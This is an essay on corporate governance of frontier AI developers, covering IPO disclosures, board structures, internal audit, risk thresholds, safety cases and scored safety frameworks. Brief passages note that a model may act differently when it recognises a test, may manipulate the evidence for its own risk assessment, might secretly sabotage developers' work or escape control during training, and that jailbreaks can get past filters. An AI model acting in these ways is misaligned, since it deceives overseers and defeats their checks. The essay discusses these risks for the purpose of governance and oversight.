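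These rules can apply to claims about safety. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that, after the 737 MAX crashes, it had misled investors about the plane's safety. Companies can also be sued for presenting a known problem as a hypothetical risk. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed such a suit against Google's parent company, which had described privacy failures as something that might happen when it had already discovered one. If Anthropic knows of an escape or a serious jailbreak, it therefore takes a legal risk by telling investors only that such things could occur.

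*Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's original filing lists 18 main risks, including that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". Some of the disclosures are more specific than the list of every conceivable problem that many companies would give. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports an estimate that 5% to 7% of revenue in the nine months to September, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke Anthropic's usage policy or terms. The estimate covers every kind of breach, so it does not measure dangerous use, but it does show how much revenue Anthropic might lose through strict enforcement.

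Anthropic also warned that there might be no single insurer able to cover an AI catastrophe, and that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with its AI agents. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that it is unclear when an agent's actions could legally bind the organisation that uses it. On regulation, Anthropic told investors about the FTC investigation and the risk of a political backlash.

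The most important safety disclosure came a week later, in an amendment on 2 November, when Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its safety framework's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, explains that meeting that definition would trigger extra safety rules. Such progress is also what the business is trying to achieve. Mowshowitz thinks the core of Anthropic's plan is AI that speeds up AI development, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. The directors will therefore have to decide whether their main commercial goal has also become a reason to slow down.

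Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger and that Anthropic wants to sound like a normal company. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow AI development unilaterally, although it will host outside evaluators. A lawyer would probably defend the restrained tone, because speculation about extinction is hard to verify and investors can sue over predictions as well as omissions.

Audited accounts add less because outside auditors check a listed company's annual financial statements, not the claims in its safety framework. A developer's spending can still show whether it is funding its promises, but internal audit or a specialist would have to check its safety controls.

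### Pressure that votes cannot stop

A listing also exposes a company to investors who want higher profits. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's founders wanted extra votes partly to insulate themselves from outside shareholders. They succeeded, and Anthropic told buyers of its public stock, who share the other 49.9% of the vote, that their votes generally could not affect any election or decision.

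Extra votes do not remove the financial pressure on Anthropic. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and had commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. If directors held back a model for six months, the founders could ignore complaints from shareholders, but Anthropic would still owe the money and might miss the targets. A falling share price would also reduce the value of employees' pay, and OpenAI's experience suggests that directors cannot ignore their staff for long.

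### Old law and custom charters compared

So far, familiar law has had more visible effect on the two companies than the structures they invented. Charity law gave the attorneys general enough leverage to stop OpenAI from ending its nonprofit's control. Anthropic's stock-market filing made the trust agreement public within three weeks of loops's complaint about secrecy, three years after the company first described the trust. By contrast, OpenAI's custom board made one dramatic decision and reversed it within days. There is no public record of Anthropic's trust stopping anything. It did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its unconditional commitment on training in February 2026, but it did not yet have a majority of directors then, and the trustees may have agreed with the change.

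*Caremark* has contributed less than charity or securities law. No Delaware court appears to have ruled on an oversight claim against the board of a frontier AI developer. The threat of a suit could plausibly influence boards before any case begins, because lawyers have told them since *Marchand* to give their main safety risk a committee and a regular place on the agenda. But the threat only makes directors pay attention. A board that listens carefully to its safety staff and then releases the model anyway has probably done all that *Caremark* requires.

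Defenders of custom charters can point to that gap. Only a charter can tell directors to put safety ahead of profit when the two conflict, and only a board with independent power can act on that instruction before anyone is harmed. Blocked releases are also a poor measure of success, because managers may drop plans they expect the trust's directors to reject. OpenAI's present structure is more promising than Anthropic's because it combines a custom duty to consider only the mission on safety issues with state officials who can enforce it in court. Anthropic's directors may weigh safety against profit, and the outsiders who can challenge their decisions are shareholders, whose own money is at stake.

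None of these arrangements works unless directors know what is happening inside the company. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

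## Three lines of defence and internal audit, taken from banking

Part-time directors mostly know what executives choose to tell them. Banks deal with this problem through the three lines model, which divides risk work among the people who take risks, the people who oversee them, and internal auditors who check both groups and report to the board. The model probably dates from the late 1990s or early 2000s and spread quickly after the 2008 financial crisis. In a 2015 survey of more than 14,500 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed it.

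Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that AI companies should adopt internal audit, as banks have. He accepts that they have to invent some methods, such as tests for dangerous abilities, but sees no reason to reinvent those that other industries already use.

### How the lines divide the work

At a bank, the first line includes the traders, who earn the profits and are responsible for keeping their risks within agreed limits. Risk managers form the second line. They help set the limits, check whether traders stay within them and challenge the traders' estimates of what their investments are worth.

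Internal auditors, the third line, check the work of the first two lines and do neither job themselves. They might take a sample of trades and see whether the traders broke a limit, whether the risk managers noticed and what happened next. The head of internal audit reports to the board's audit committee, which consists mainly of directors from outside the company. Schuett explains that the chief risk officer tells directors how large the risks are, while the head of audit tells them how far they can trust that account.

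At an AI developer, the research and product teams are the first line. The second line would include risk managers and lawyers, and perhaps some safety staff. Safety researchers are hard to place because many of them build safeguards. A team that trains a classifier to block dangerous biology questions does first-line work, so someone else should judge whether the classifier is good enough.

The third line, internal audit, would be a new department at most young AI companies. An engineer who checks a colleague's tests does not fill this role, because the engineer still works for managers who want to release the model.

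### A model near the biological threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use biological or chemical weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Suppose a developer with a similar threshold gets ambiguous test results three weeks before a launch. Novices who used the model wrote better plans than novices who had only the internet, but their plans still contained serious mistakes.

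The research lead has to decide what these results mean. The team runs more tests, including some on a version without safeguards, and measures how often the classifiers block dangerous requests. It concludes that the model may have crossed the threshold but that the safeguards are strong enough, and recommends release. The team may be right, but it has spent months working towards the launch.

The risk managers then look for weaknesses in that case. They ask whether the novices had enough time, whether the testers gave the model the tools a real attacker would have, and whether the outside experts attacked the final version of the classifiers. If the answers are poor, the chief risk officer can raise an objection with the chief executive and take the disagreement to the board's risk committee.

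The auditors compare the tests with the company's safety framework, interview the testers and check that the classifier in the finished product is the one the experts attacked. They do not decide whether the model is dangerous. If they discover that the research team abandoned a test after the early results looked bad, and that nobody told the risk managers, they report this to the audit committee, and the directors can insist that the test be repeated before the launch.

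An engineer who knew about the abandoned test could also report it directly to the auditors. Schuett admits that handling such reports is not a typical job for internal audit, but he thinks employees would trust a department that does not answer to their managers. Reporting to the auditors would also keep dangerous technical details inside the company.

The auditors should not approve the release themselves, because they would later have to audit their own decision. They also need to have examined the company's biological testing before the ambiguous results arrive, because three weeks is too short for a normal audit.

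### What the auditors would examine

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) work out the practical choices and divide the audits into three levels.

A model-level audit checks whether the tests for dangerous abilities accurately reflect what the model can do, and whether its safeguards withstand attack. Such an audit gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it requires scarce specialists and goes out of date as soon as someone discovers a new jailbreak. It also cannot show whether a thief could copy the model's weights.

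A system-level audit covers the controls around the model. Auditors check, for example, who can use the model before release, whether the company would notice misuse and how quickly staff could respond. They can borrow many methods from computer-security work. They might establish that the company would detect a jailbreak without learning how often jailbreaks succeed.

A governance-level audit examines who makes decisions, what information they receive and whether the company follows its safety framework. It is the cheapest kind of audit, and its findings stay valid longest. However, it can miss technical failures when a company's procedures look sound. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit agency that had documented its policies for handling security problems but failed to fix a known vulnerability, which hackers exploited in 2017. In the biological example, a governance audit might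 confirm that the right executives read the test results before approving the release, but miss that the test itself was worthless.

Their sample plan allows 100 days to audit tests for hacking ability, 100 to audit classifiers and 80 to audit incident response. Those three audits alone would take one auditor more than a working year.

Staffing internal audit involves a trade-off between access and credibility. Employees can work inside the company's security systems and learn how its teams behave, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An auditor recruited from the safety team might have to review a control they helped to build. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but the developer has to share confidential information with it, and the firm may hope to sell the developer other services. Gomez and colleagues prefer a permanent head of audit who brings in specialists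 when necessary. A company can also change its arrangements as it grows. Monzo, a British online bank, began with fully outsourced internal audit in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

Auditors normally expect access to everything they need, which at an AI developer could include the weights of an unreleased model. Each additional person with access gives spies another target. The company could make auditors work in a secure room, limit their time and record what they do. OpenAI used similar limits when it let Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, read the private reasoning of two of its models. If a company refuses access even on those terms, its auditors should tell the board that they can offer only limited assurance. Without interviews and incident records, for instance, they can judge whether a control looks sensible but not whether anyone uses it.

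### Three releases between annual audits

Companies usually audit their riskiest areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that a major AI model comes out about every 110 days. A developer releasing models at that rate would release about three between annual audits. By the next audit, a finding about a classifier might describe software that the company had already replaced several times.

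The threat can change just as fast. In August 2025 Anthropic described cyberattacks in which people used its model but still directed the operation closely. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out most of the operation. Auditors following a plan written that summer could have spent too little time on the more urgent risk.

Annual audits are even worse at catching problems during internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) notes that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, an earlier model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. An audit on one random day a year would have had about a one-in-nine chance of falling within those six weeks.

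Auditing everything every quarter would be a poor solution because a formal audit takes weeks, and the people who must answer the auditors' questions are often the ones who test the models. Gomez and colleagues would keep annual audits for decision-making and other slow-changing subjects, and examine the fastest-changing controls more often after an incident or an unexpected jump in ability. They also suggest rapid reviews of six to eight weeks, which fit between two releases. Software could check some controls continuously, for example by reporting whenever someone opens an unreleased model without permission, but someone would have to audit the software too.

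### What developers have adopted

Schuett found no public evidence that any frontier AI developer had an internal audit function, though he noted that they might have one without disclosing it or might call it something else. By late 2026 some companies had adopted parts of the three lines model, but their safety documents show little evidence of a complete third line.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) comes closer to the banking model than Anthropic's policy does, because it puts the company's rules for its most advanced models under "independent internal audit and board oversight". Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* also describes a central process that checks whether teams have dealt with the risks before release, which resembles second-line work. Executives make the final decision. The framework does not set an audit schedule or report any audit results.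 Microsoft and Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent, had internal auditors long before they had frontier frameworks, so having an audit department does not show that anyone in it has examined biological testing.

Anthropic instead has its experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it, and then the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether it is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report after that decision. Their approval is needed only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create similar risks.

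The Anthropic policy provides several checks. Staff can report violations anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on those reports. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Reports. The company promises regular internal reviews of how it applies the policy, and roughly once a year it will pay an outside organisation to check whether it followed the main procedures. In April, Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewer. But the policy does not assign the internal reviews to auditors independent of management, and that independence is the central feature of the third line.

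Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to make someone responsible for assuring the board that their risk management works, but they can choose who.

Outside testers such as METR and Britain's AI Security Institute may discover that a model can carry out a cyberattack, but they do not usually find out whether the developer's executives saw the result or whether its staff followed the safety framework. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that outside auditors examine the whole company, including its security and internal use of models, with four levels of assurance. These auditors would visit from time to time, whereas an internal auditor could attend the meeting where executives discuss a worrying test result.

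### Failures at banks before and after 2008

Large banks already had risk managers and internal auditors when the financial crisis began. The Swiss bank UBS lost $18.7 billion on American mortgage investments in 2007. According to the bank's account to shareholders, its traders had insured some investments against only the first 2% to 4% of losses, but its systems treated them as fully protected, so they barely appeared in its main measure of risk. The risk managers also relied too heavily on the investments' top credit ratings. A second line that accepts the first line's assumptions adds little protection. An AI risk team could make the same mistake by relying on the research team's tests without asking what they measure.

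Regulators responded to the crisis by recommending the three lines model more strongly, but the failures continued. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on trades by a unit in its London office. The unit had broken its risk limits more than 330 times in four months, according to a US Senate investigation. It had also adopted a new calculation that roughly halved its reported risk, partly because of a spreadsheet error. The Securities and Exchange Commission later found that senior managers had failed to tell the board's audit committee what they knew about problems with the unit's valuations.

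In 2013 a British parliamentary commission concluded that the three lines model had given banks "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that responsibility had become blurred, much of the work was box-ticking, and risk managers and auditors lacked the status to challenge the staff who brought in revenue.

Wells Fargo's third line also failed. Under pressure to meet sales targets, employees of the American bank opened up to 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised. In January 2025 a federal bank regulator ordered the former chief auditor to pay $7 million for his part in the failure.

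These scandals do not prove the model is useless, since banks without it might have done worse. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) scored large American banks on the strength and independence of their risk management. Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) found that banks did better in the crisis if their chief risk officer reported to the board rather than to the chief executive. Neither study proves cause and effect, because more cautious banks may have chosen stronger risk managers.

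There is less evidence about internal audit. A survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. The sample was small, and the survey measured opinion. No good study has established whether the three lines model as a whole makes organisations safer. The evidence from banks does suggest that a developer should care less about having three lines on an organisation chart than about whether its chief risk officer and chief auditor can reach the board without going through the chief executive.

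### What Sarbanes-Oxley cost

In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit at the American telecoms company WorldCom, discovered that the company had disguised billions of dollars of ordinary expenses as investments. She reported to the finance director, who asked her to delay the audit. She went to the chair of the board's audit committee instead, and the company soon admitted to a $3.8 billion fraud, which investigators later put at about $11 billion.

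Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following month. Section 404 requires managers of listed companies to assess the controls that keep their accounts accurate. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

The Securities and Exchange Commission had expected managers' assessments to cost an average of $91,000 per company a year, not counting the outside auditor. In a 2005 survey of 217 mostly large companies by a finance executives' association, the average total for the first year was $4.36 million. Costs fell after regulators told companies and auditors to concentrate on the most important risks. A 2009 study by the Commission found that the average for companies subject to both requirements had dropped from $2.87 million to $2.33 million. Such costs are trivial for a company that spends billions on computing power, but they can be a serious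 burden for a small one. Peter Iliev (2010) compared companies just above and just below the size at which section 404 first applied, and found that the rules led companies to report earnings more cautiously but reduced the market value of small companies overall.

Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay (2017) studied small companies exempt from getting an outside auditor's opinion on their controls. They estimated that the exemption saved these companies $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some of them failed to report and fix weak controls, which lowered their earnings by about $719 million. Investors were also slow to discover the problems and overvalued the companies by about $935 million. These estimates suggest that outside checks can be worth more than they cost, even at companies where the fees seem heavy.

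The checks still miss a lot. Sarah Rice and David Weber (2012) studied companies that had to correct their accounts and later turned out to have had serious control weaknesses. Only a minority had reported those weaknesses at the time.

All these benefits concern accounts, for which auditors have detailed standards and can often establish the right answer. Neither is true of a developer's biological tests. The law will still affect Anthropic, which normally has to include its first section 404 assessment in its second annual report as a listed company. That assessment will cover controls over its revenue figures but not over its models.

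### The objections at an AI developer

Schuett answers several of the complaints about banks. He thinks responsibility blurs when companies apply the model badly, and that they can prevent this by stating clearly who does what. Anthropic's policy shows how easily the lines can mix. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, oversees the policy and is among those who receive reports of violations. A board member can receive complaints about the officer, which helps, but one person still does work that the banking model would divide.

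Schuett wants auditors to attend meetings and interview staff as well as read documents, so that audits don't become box-ticking. That would help them notice a team that completes every form but never considers delaying a launch. Noticing such a team is much harder if the auditors' instructions cover only procedure. Anthropic's annual outside review will look at "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewers could find that the company followed every required step even if it made a bad decision.

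Executives may also resent the delay. Schuett replies that rushed releases can be expensive, citing the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. But Bard's mistakes embarrassed the company immediately, while a weak biological safeguard might never cause visible harm, so managers have less commercial reason to welcome an auditor who finds one.

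A more serious obstacle is that few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. Schuett proposes training auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing, and letting both use AI in their work. Training can teach auditors to spot an abandoned test, but it cannot settle questions that scientists have not answered, such as how well a good score in a laboratory exercise predicts a novice's chance of making a weapon. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes such questions from cases where experts agree on what to do but companies fail to do it. Internal auditors can help a great deal with those failures. On unsettled scientific questions, the most useful thing they can tell directors may be that the evidence does not support the presenters' confidence.

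Using AI to fill the gap is also risky. The Anthropic policy warns that future systems may do much of the research behind a risk assessment and be able to manipulate the evidence. An auditor who relied on the same model to check that evidence would not be checking it independently.

Cooper succeeded at WorldCom because the audit committee was willing to act against a powerful executive. In its October filing, Anthropic listed the chief executive's sister, Daniela Amodei, as both president and chair of the board, and said the founders would hold a majority of the vote on most matters by the time the share offering was complete. American rules still require listed companies to have an independent audit committee, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic applied to list, does not require an internal audit department, as the New York Stock Exchange does. A chief auditor at Anthropic could therefore report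 to independent directors and still need the founders' goodwill to get staff, access and attention.

Schuett recognises that managers can influence internal auditors informally. He wants outside auditors and testers to work alongside the internal ones, and does not think developers should "grade their own homework" for ever. He expects governments to regulate frontier AI eventually, and thinks they could make internal audit compulsory, as European regulators already do for banks.

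## Risk thresholds and safety cases, taken from nuclear power and aviation

An auditor can tell directors whether a company followed its safety framework, but not whether the framework allows too much risk. To judge that, the company needs to set a risk tolerance, the level of risk it will accept, and show that its models stay within it. Aircraft makers and nuclear operators have done both for decades, and some researchers want frontier AI developers to do the same.

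### One failure in a billion hours

The FAA has one of the best-known risk limits. A failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of nonstop flight by a single aircraft.

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the limit comes from an overall goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours caused by an aircraft's systems. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 possible failures that could each kill people, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A*, the 1988 guidance behind the limit, sets lower permitted probabilities for more severe failures.

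British nuclear regulation has two limits for the risk of death per plant per year. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives them as 1 in 10,000, above which the risk is unacceptable, and 1 in a million, below which it is broadly acceptable. Between the two, an operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

To check whether a design meets a risk limit, engineers break an accident into steps. A fault tree traces a disaster back to the failures that could cause it, while an event tree traces one failure forward to its possible outcomes. Suppose a reactor loses outside power once every ten years, its backup generators fail to start one time in a thousand, and its core melts if both happen. The chance of a meltdown by this route is 1 in 10,000 a year. If that exceeds the limit, the operator can add another generator and calculate again. Failure rates for generators,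 pumps and valves come from years of test and maintenance records.

Multiplying the probabilities of individual failures to estimate the chance of a joint failure works only if the failures are independent. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power, and the tsunami it caused disabled nearly all the backup generators.

The estimate also depends on how people behave. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a fault in the 737 MAX's flight-control software within about four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. After the two crashes, Congress told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of pilots' response times. The FAA did so in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced the 1988 guidance.

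### How SaferAI adapts the method

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI, applies this approach to AI developers. It divides risk management into identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance.

To identify risks, a developer starts with published lists and may leave out a listed risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or does not apply to the model. Testers then search for dangers missing from the lists. For example, a company might assume that a model could help with a biological weapon only by using knowledge from its training data. If the model can read very long documents, it might instead draw that knowledge from papers that the user supplies, and the company would have to revise its assessment. Finally, the developer breaks each danger into steps, as a nuclear engineer would.

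In the analysis stage, the developer sets a risk tolerance, ideally as a probability and a severity of harm per year. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set this tolerance, but they want developers to set and document their own until a regulator does. If the severity is hard to quantify, the developer can describe an event and set a maximum probability for it. Campos and colleagues give as one example a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

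Nobody can measure a yearly chance of disaster directly, so the developer translates the risk tolerance into indicators it can measure. A key risk indicator, such as the model's score on a hacking test, shows how dangerous the model is. A key control indicator, such as how often users get past the safeguards, shows how well the safeguards work. Once the risk indicator reaches a threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching one. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, needs a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. If the developer cannot achieve the required control, it must stop development until it can.

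Linking a test score to a probability is the difficult part. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts in several rounds. The experts might say which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. Scores on a test built from such tasks could then be related to real-world risk. They concede that making these links is still hard. The links can also go out of date quickly, as leading models passed 60% on Cybench within a year of its publication.

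Treatment means putting the safeguards in place, some to protect the model's weights from theft and others to limit what users can do with the model. Once a model could cause great harm by itself, the developer would also need positive evidence that it won't. In early 2025, no method could provide strong evidence of this for large language models. The developer has to keep measuring risks and controls during training as well as after release, because a model might escape its developer's control before training ends.

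Governance determines who makes these decisions and who checks them, much as the three lines model does. Campos and colleagues want most of the work finished before the final training run, because developers can predict from smaller models roughly which thresholds a larger one will reach, and because commercial pressure to weaken a limit grows as a release date approaches.

### An invented example

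The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 40 criminal groups a year try to shut down a large hospital network, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success with existing tools. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.04 a year, or one every 25 years. A new model would raise the chance to 5 in 1,000 for any group that got help from it. If all 40 groups got help, the expected number would rise to 0.2 a year, or one every five years.

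The developer has decided that its model may add no more than 0.02 attacks a year, or one every 50 years. Without safeguards it would add 0.16, eight times the limit. The safeguards therefore have to stop at least seven of every eight groups from getting useful help.

| Situation | Groups that get help | Expected attacks a year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 0.040 | – |
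| Model without safeguards | 40 | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| Safeguards stop 90% of groups | 4 | 0.056 | 0.016 |
| A jailbreak spreads and safeguards stop only 50% | 20 | 0.120 | 0.080 |

Safeguards that stop 90% of groups only just meet the limit. If a published jailbreak lets half the groups through, the developer has to repair the safeguards or withdraw the model.

The developer also has to choose its control indicator carefully. A filter that blocks 90% of dangerous requests stops fewer than 90% of attackers, because they can rephrase a request and try again. If every try had an independent 10% chance of getting through, about 88% of attackers would succeed within 20 tries. The useful measure is the share of determined attackers who fail, which takes longer to test and requires skilled testers.

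The least reliable number here is probably the chance of success with the model's help. If that chance were really 15 in 1,000, the model would add 0.056 attacks a year, nearly three times the limit, even with the 90% safeguards. Developers can allow for such errors with a safety margin, which the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for. *Open Problems* finds that companies' thresholds often lack such a margin.

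The example counts only the risk that the model adds to what criminals could already do. Many developers also count only added risk, but they use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and their competitors' models. If each new model is compared only with the previous one, total risk can keep rising even though every release passes. Ten releases that each added 0.016 attacks a year would together add 0.16, as much as the unprotected model in the example. European transport regulation avoids this by requiring that a new system pose no more risk than the best existing ones.

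### Arguing that a model is safe

A developer that has done this analysis still has to convince other people. In other industries, companies do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the practice began formally in Britain and has spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram that links each claim to its evidence, and they update it until the system goes out of use.

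A very short safety case for the invented hospital example might run as follows.

- Claim: offering the model on the company's own website, with its safeguards, adds no more than 0.02 successful hospital attacks a year.
- Argument: the model could exceed that limit if it helped attackers more than expected, if more than one group in eight got past the safeguards, or if thieves copied the weights and ran the model without them. The company has tested each possibility and found it sufficiently unlikely.
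- Evidence: a trial in which hackers attacked a replica hospital network with and without the model; a month-long test in which 36 of 40 outside teams failed to get past the safeguards; and an independent audit of the company's security.

A critical reader could find at least two problems with this argument. Forty teams is a small sample, so the safeguards' true success rate could plausibly be as low as 76%, below the 87.5% that the claim requires. The argument also leaves out employees, who might misuse a copy without safeguards. Both problems would be harder to see in a list of test scores alone.

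In a safety case, a developer can accept that a model is dangerous and rely on controls to prevent harm. For a weaker model, the developer can argue that it lacks the ability to do serious harm, but then the tests must bring out everything the model can do. A developer might also argue that a capable model would not try to cause harm, but this is much harder to support because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

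Safety cases can also give false reassurance. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. Most of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. A new AI model has no such record to make people complacent, but its developer has a stronger commercial reason to want a favourable conclusion.

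### What developers have published

No developer appears to have published a full safety case for the release of a frontier model. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have come closest.

Google DeepMind's framework provides for safety cases when a model reaches certain thresholds. In 2025 its researchers published tests that could form part of one. They argued that a model cannot secretly work against its developers if it is bad at avoiding detection and knows little about its own situation. In October 2025 Anthropic argued in a pilot report that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work was very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report. Anthropic's policy now requires Risk Reports, which contain similar arguments about a wider range of threats.

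OpenAI's staff write one report on a model's dangerous abilities and another on its safeguards, and submit them to an internal advisory group. The two reports together could contain much of what a safety case needs, but OpenAI's framework does not explain why its safeguards would keep the risk below a stated level.

### Twelve frameworks scored

SaferAI later turned its framework into a marking scheme. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety documents of 12 companies on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. They weighted the four parts of SaferAI's framework equally, and generally gave lower scores when a company said it "may" do something than when it said it will.

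| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
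| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best available | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

The last row shows that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best commitment any of the 12 companies had made on each criterion. The best commitment on 16 of the 65 criteria came from a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

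No company stated a risk tolerance as both a probability and a severity. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. No company promised a measurable level of protection against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. All 12 companies scored zero on letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

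Some companies had made their frameworks vaguer. Google DeepMind's framework had given an example of a dangerous acceleration in AI development: a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 pace. The next version dropped the number. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific thresholds, and its Grok 4 model exceeded the ones for hacking in July 2025. The final framework, published in August, left them out.

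These scores measure documents, and a company may do more or less than its document describes. Stelling and colleagues also checked only whether a commitment existed, not whether it was well designed. SaferAI wrote the marking scheme and had also helped write the framework of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates that came third. But the researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores, so G42's rivals can check them.

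Later grades put Anthropic and OpenAI first and second again. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had seven experts grade nine companies' safety frameworks under the same four headings. Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The experts used their own judgement instead of a fixed checklist, so comparing these grades with the earlier ones can't show whether frameworks improved. The experts found that the documents were fuller than before, but that promises to pause were weaker and some thresholds still lacked numbers.

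### Why Microsoft and Amazon scored lower

Microsoft and Amazon are large, long-established companies with mature corporate governance, yet each scored about half as much as Anthropic and OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's later grades cover neither company. Stelling and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need different governance practices, that the two companies may not have applied their experience to their frameworks, or that they may face less outside pressure to publish detailed commitments.

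The individual scores support the first two explanations, because Microsoft and Amazon did best on subjects that a large software company already understands. Microsoft scored highest of all 12 companies on naming the executives responsible for risks, involving internal auditors and describing its governance. Amazon scored highest on protecting a model's weights, with nearly three pages on encryption and other security measures.

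Both companies had much less to say about which AI risks to look for and how much risk to accept. Microsoft scored 7% on risk identification and OpenAI scored 32%, the widest gap between them in any of the four parts. Microsoft's widest gap with Anthropic was in governance, where Anthropic gained marks for arrangements designed for frontier AI, such as its Responsible Scaling Officer and Long-Term Benefit Trust. A company can therefore have a respected audit department and still lack a clear standard for its auditors to apply to a model.

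The third explanation is harder to check. A company with less capable models may reasonably write a shorter framework, and Microsoft and Amazon may do more internally than they publish.

### Missing science and missing effort

In governance, the best available score is 75% and the median is 20%. Stelling and colleagues think this gap may exist because companies have not adopted practices that banks and airlines already use. In analysis and evaluation, the best commitments together score only 39%, which suggests that nobody has a good method yet.

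*Open Problems* separates the two kinds of difficulty more carefully and adds a third between them. It classifies 39 problems by their main cause. Eight come from a lack of scientific or technical consensus. For instance, researchers do not know how to remove dangerous knowledge from a model so that a skilled attacker cannot bring it back, or how to design tests that stay valid as models improve.

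Another 12 are failures to apply methods that experts broadly agree on. They include weak oversight of models used internally, inconsistent criteria for accepting risk, and incident reports that do not lead to repairs. Better management or regulation could fix much of this without a scientific breakthrough.

The largest group contains 19 problems in which frontier AI does not fit established risk management. One standard technique, for example, is to examine how each part of a system might depart from its intended function. This works for a valve, which has one or two functions, but a general-purpose model can do thousands of things that its developer never specifically intended. Developers could try the technique, but somebody would have to redesign it first.

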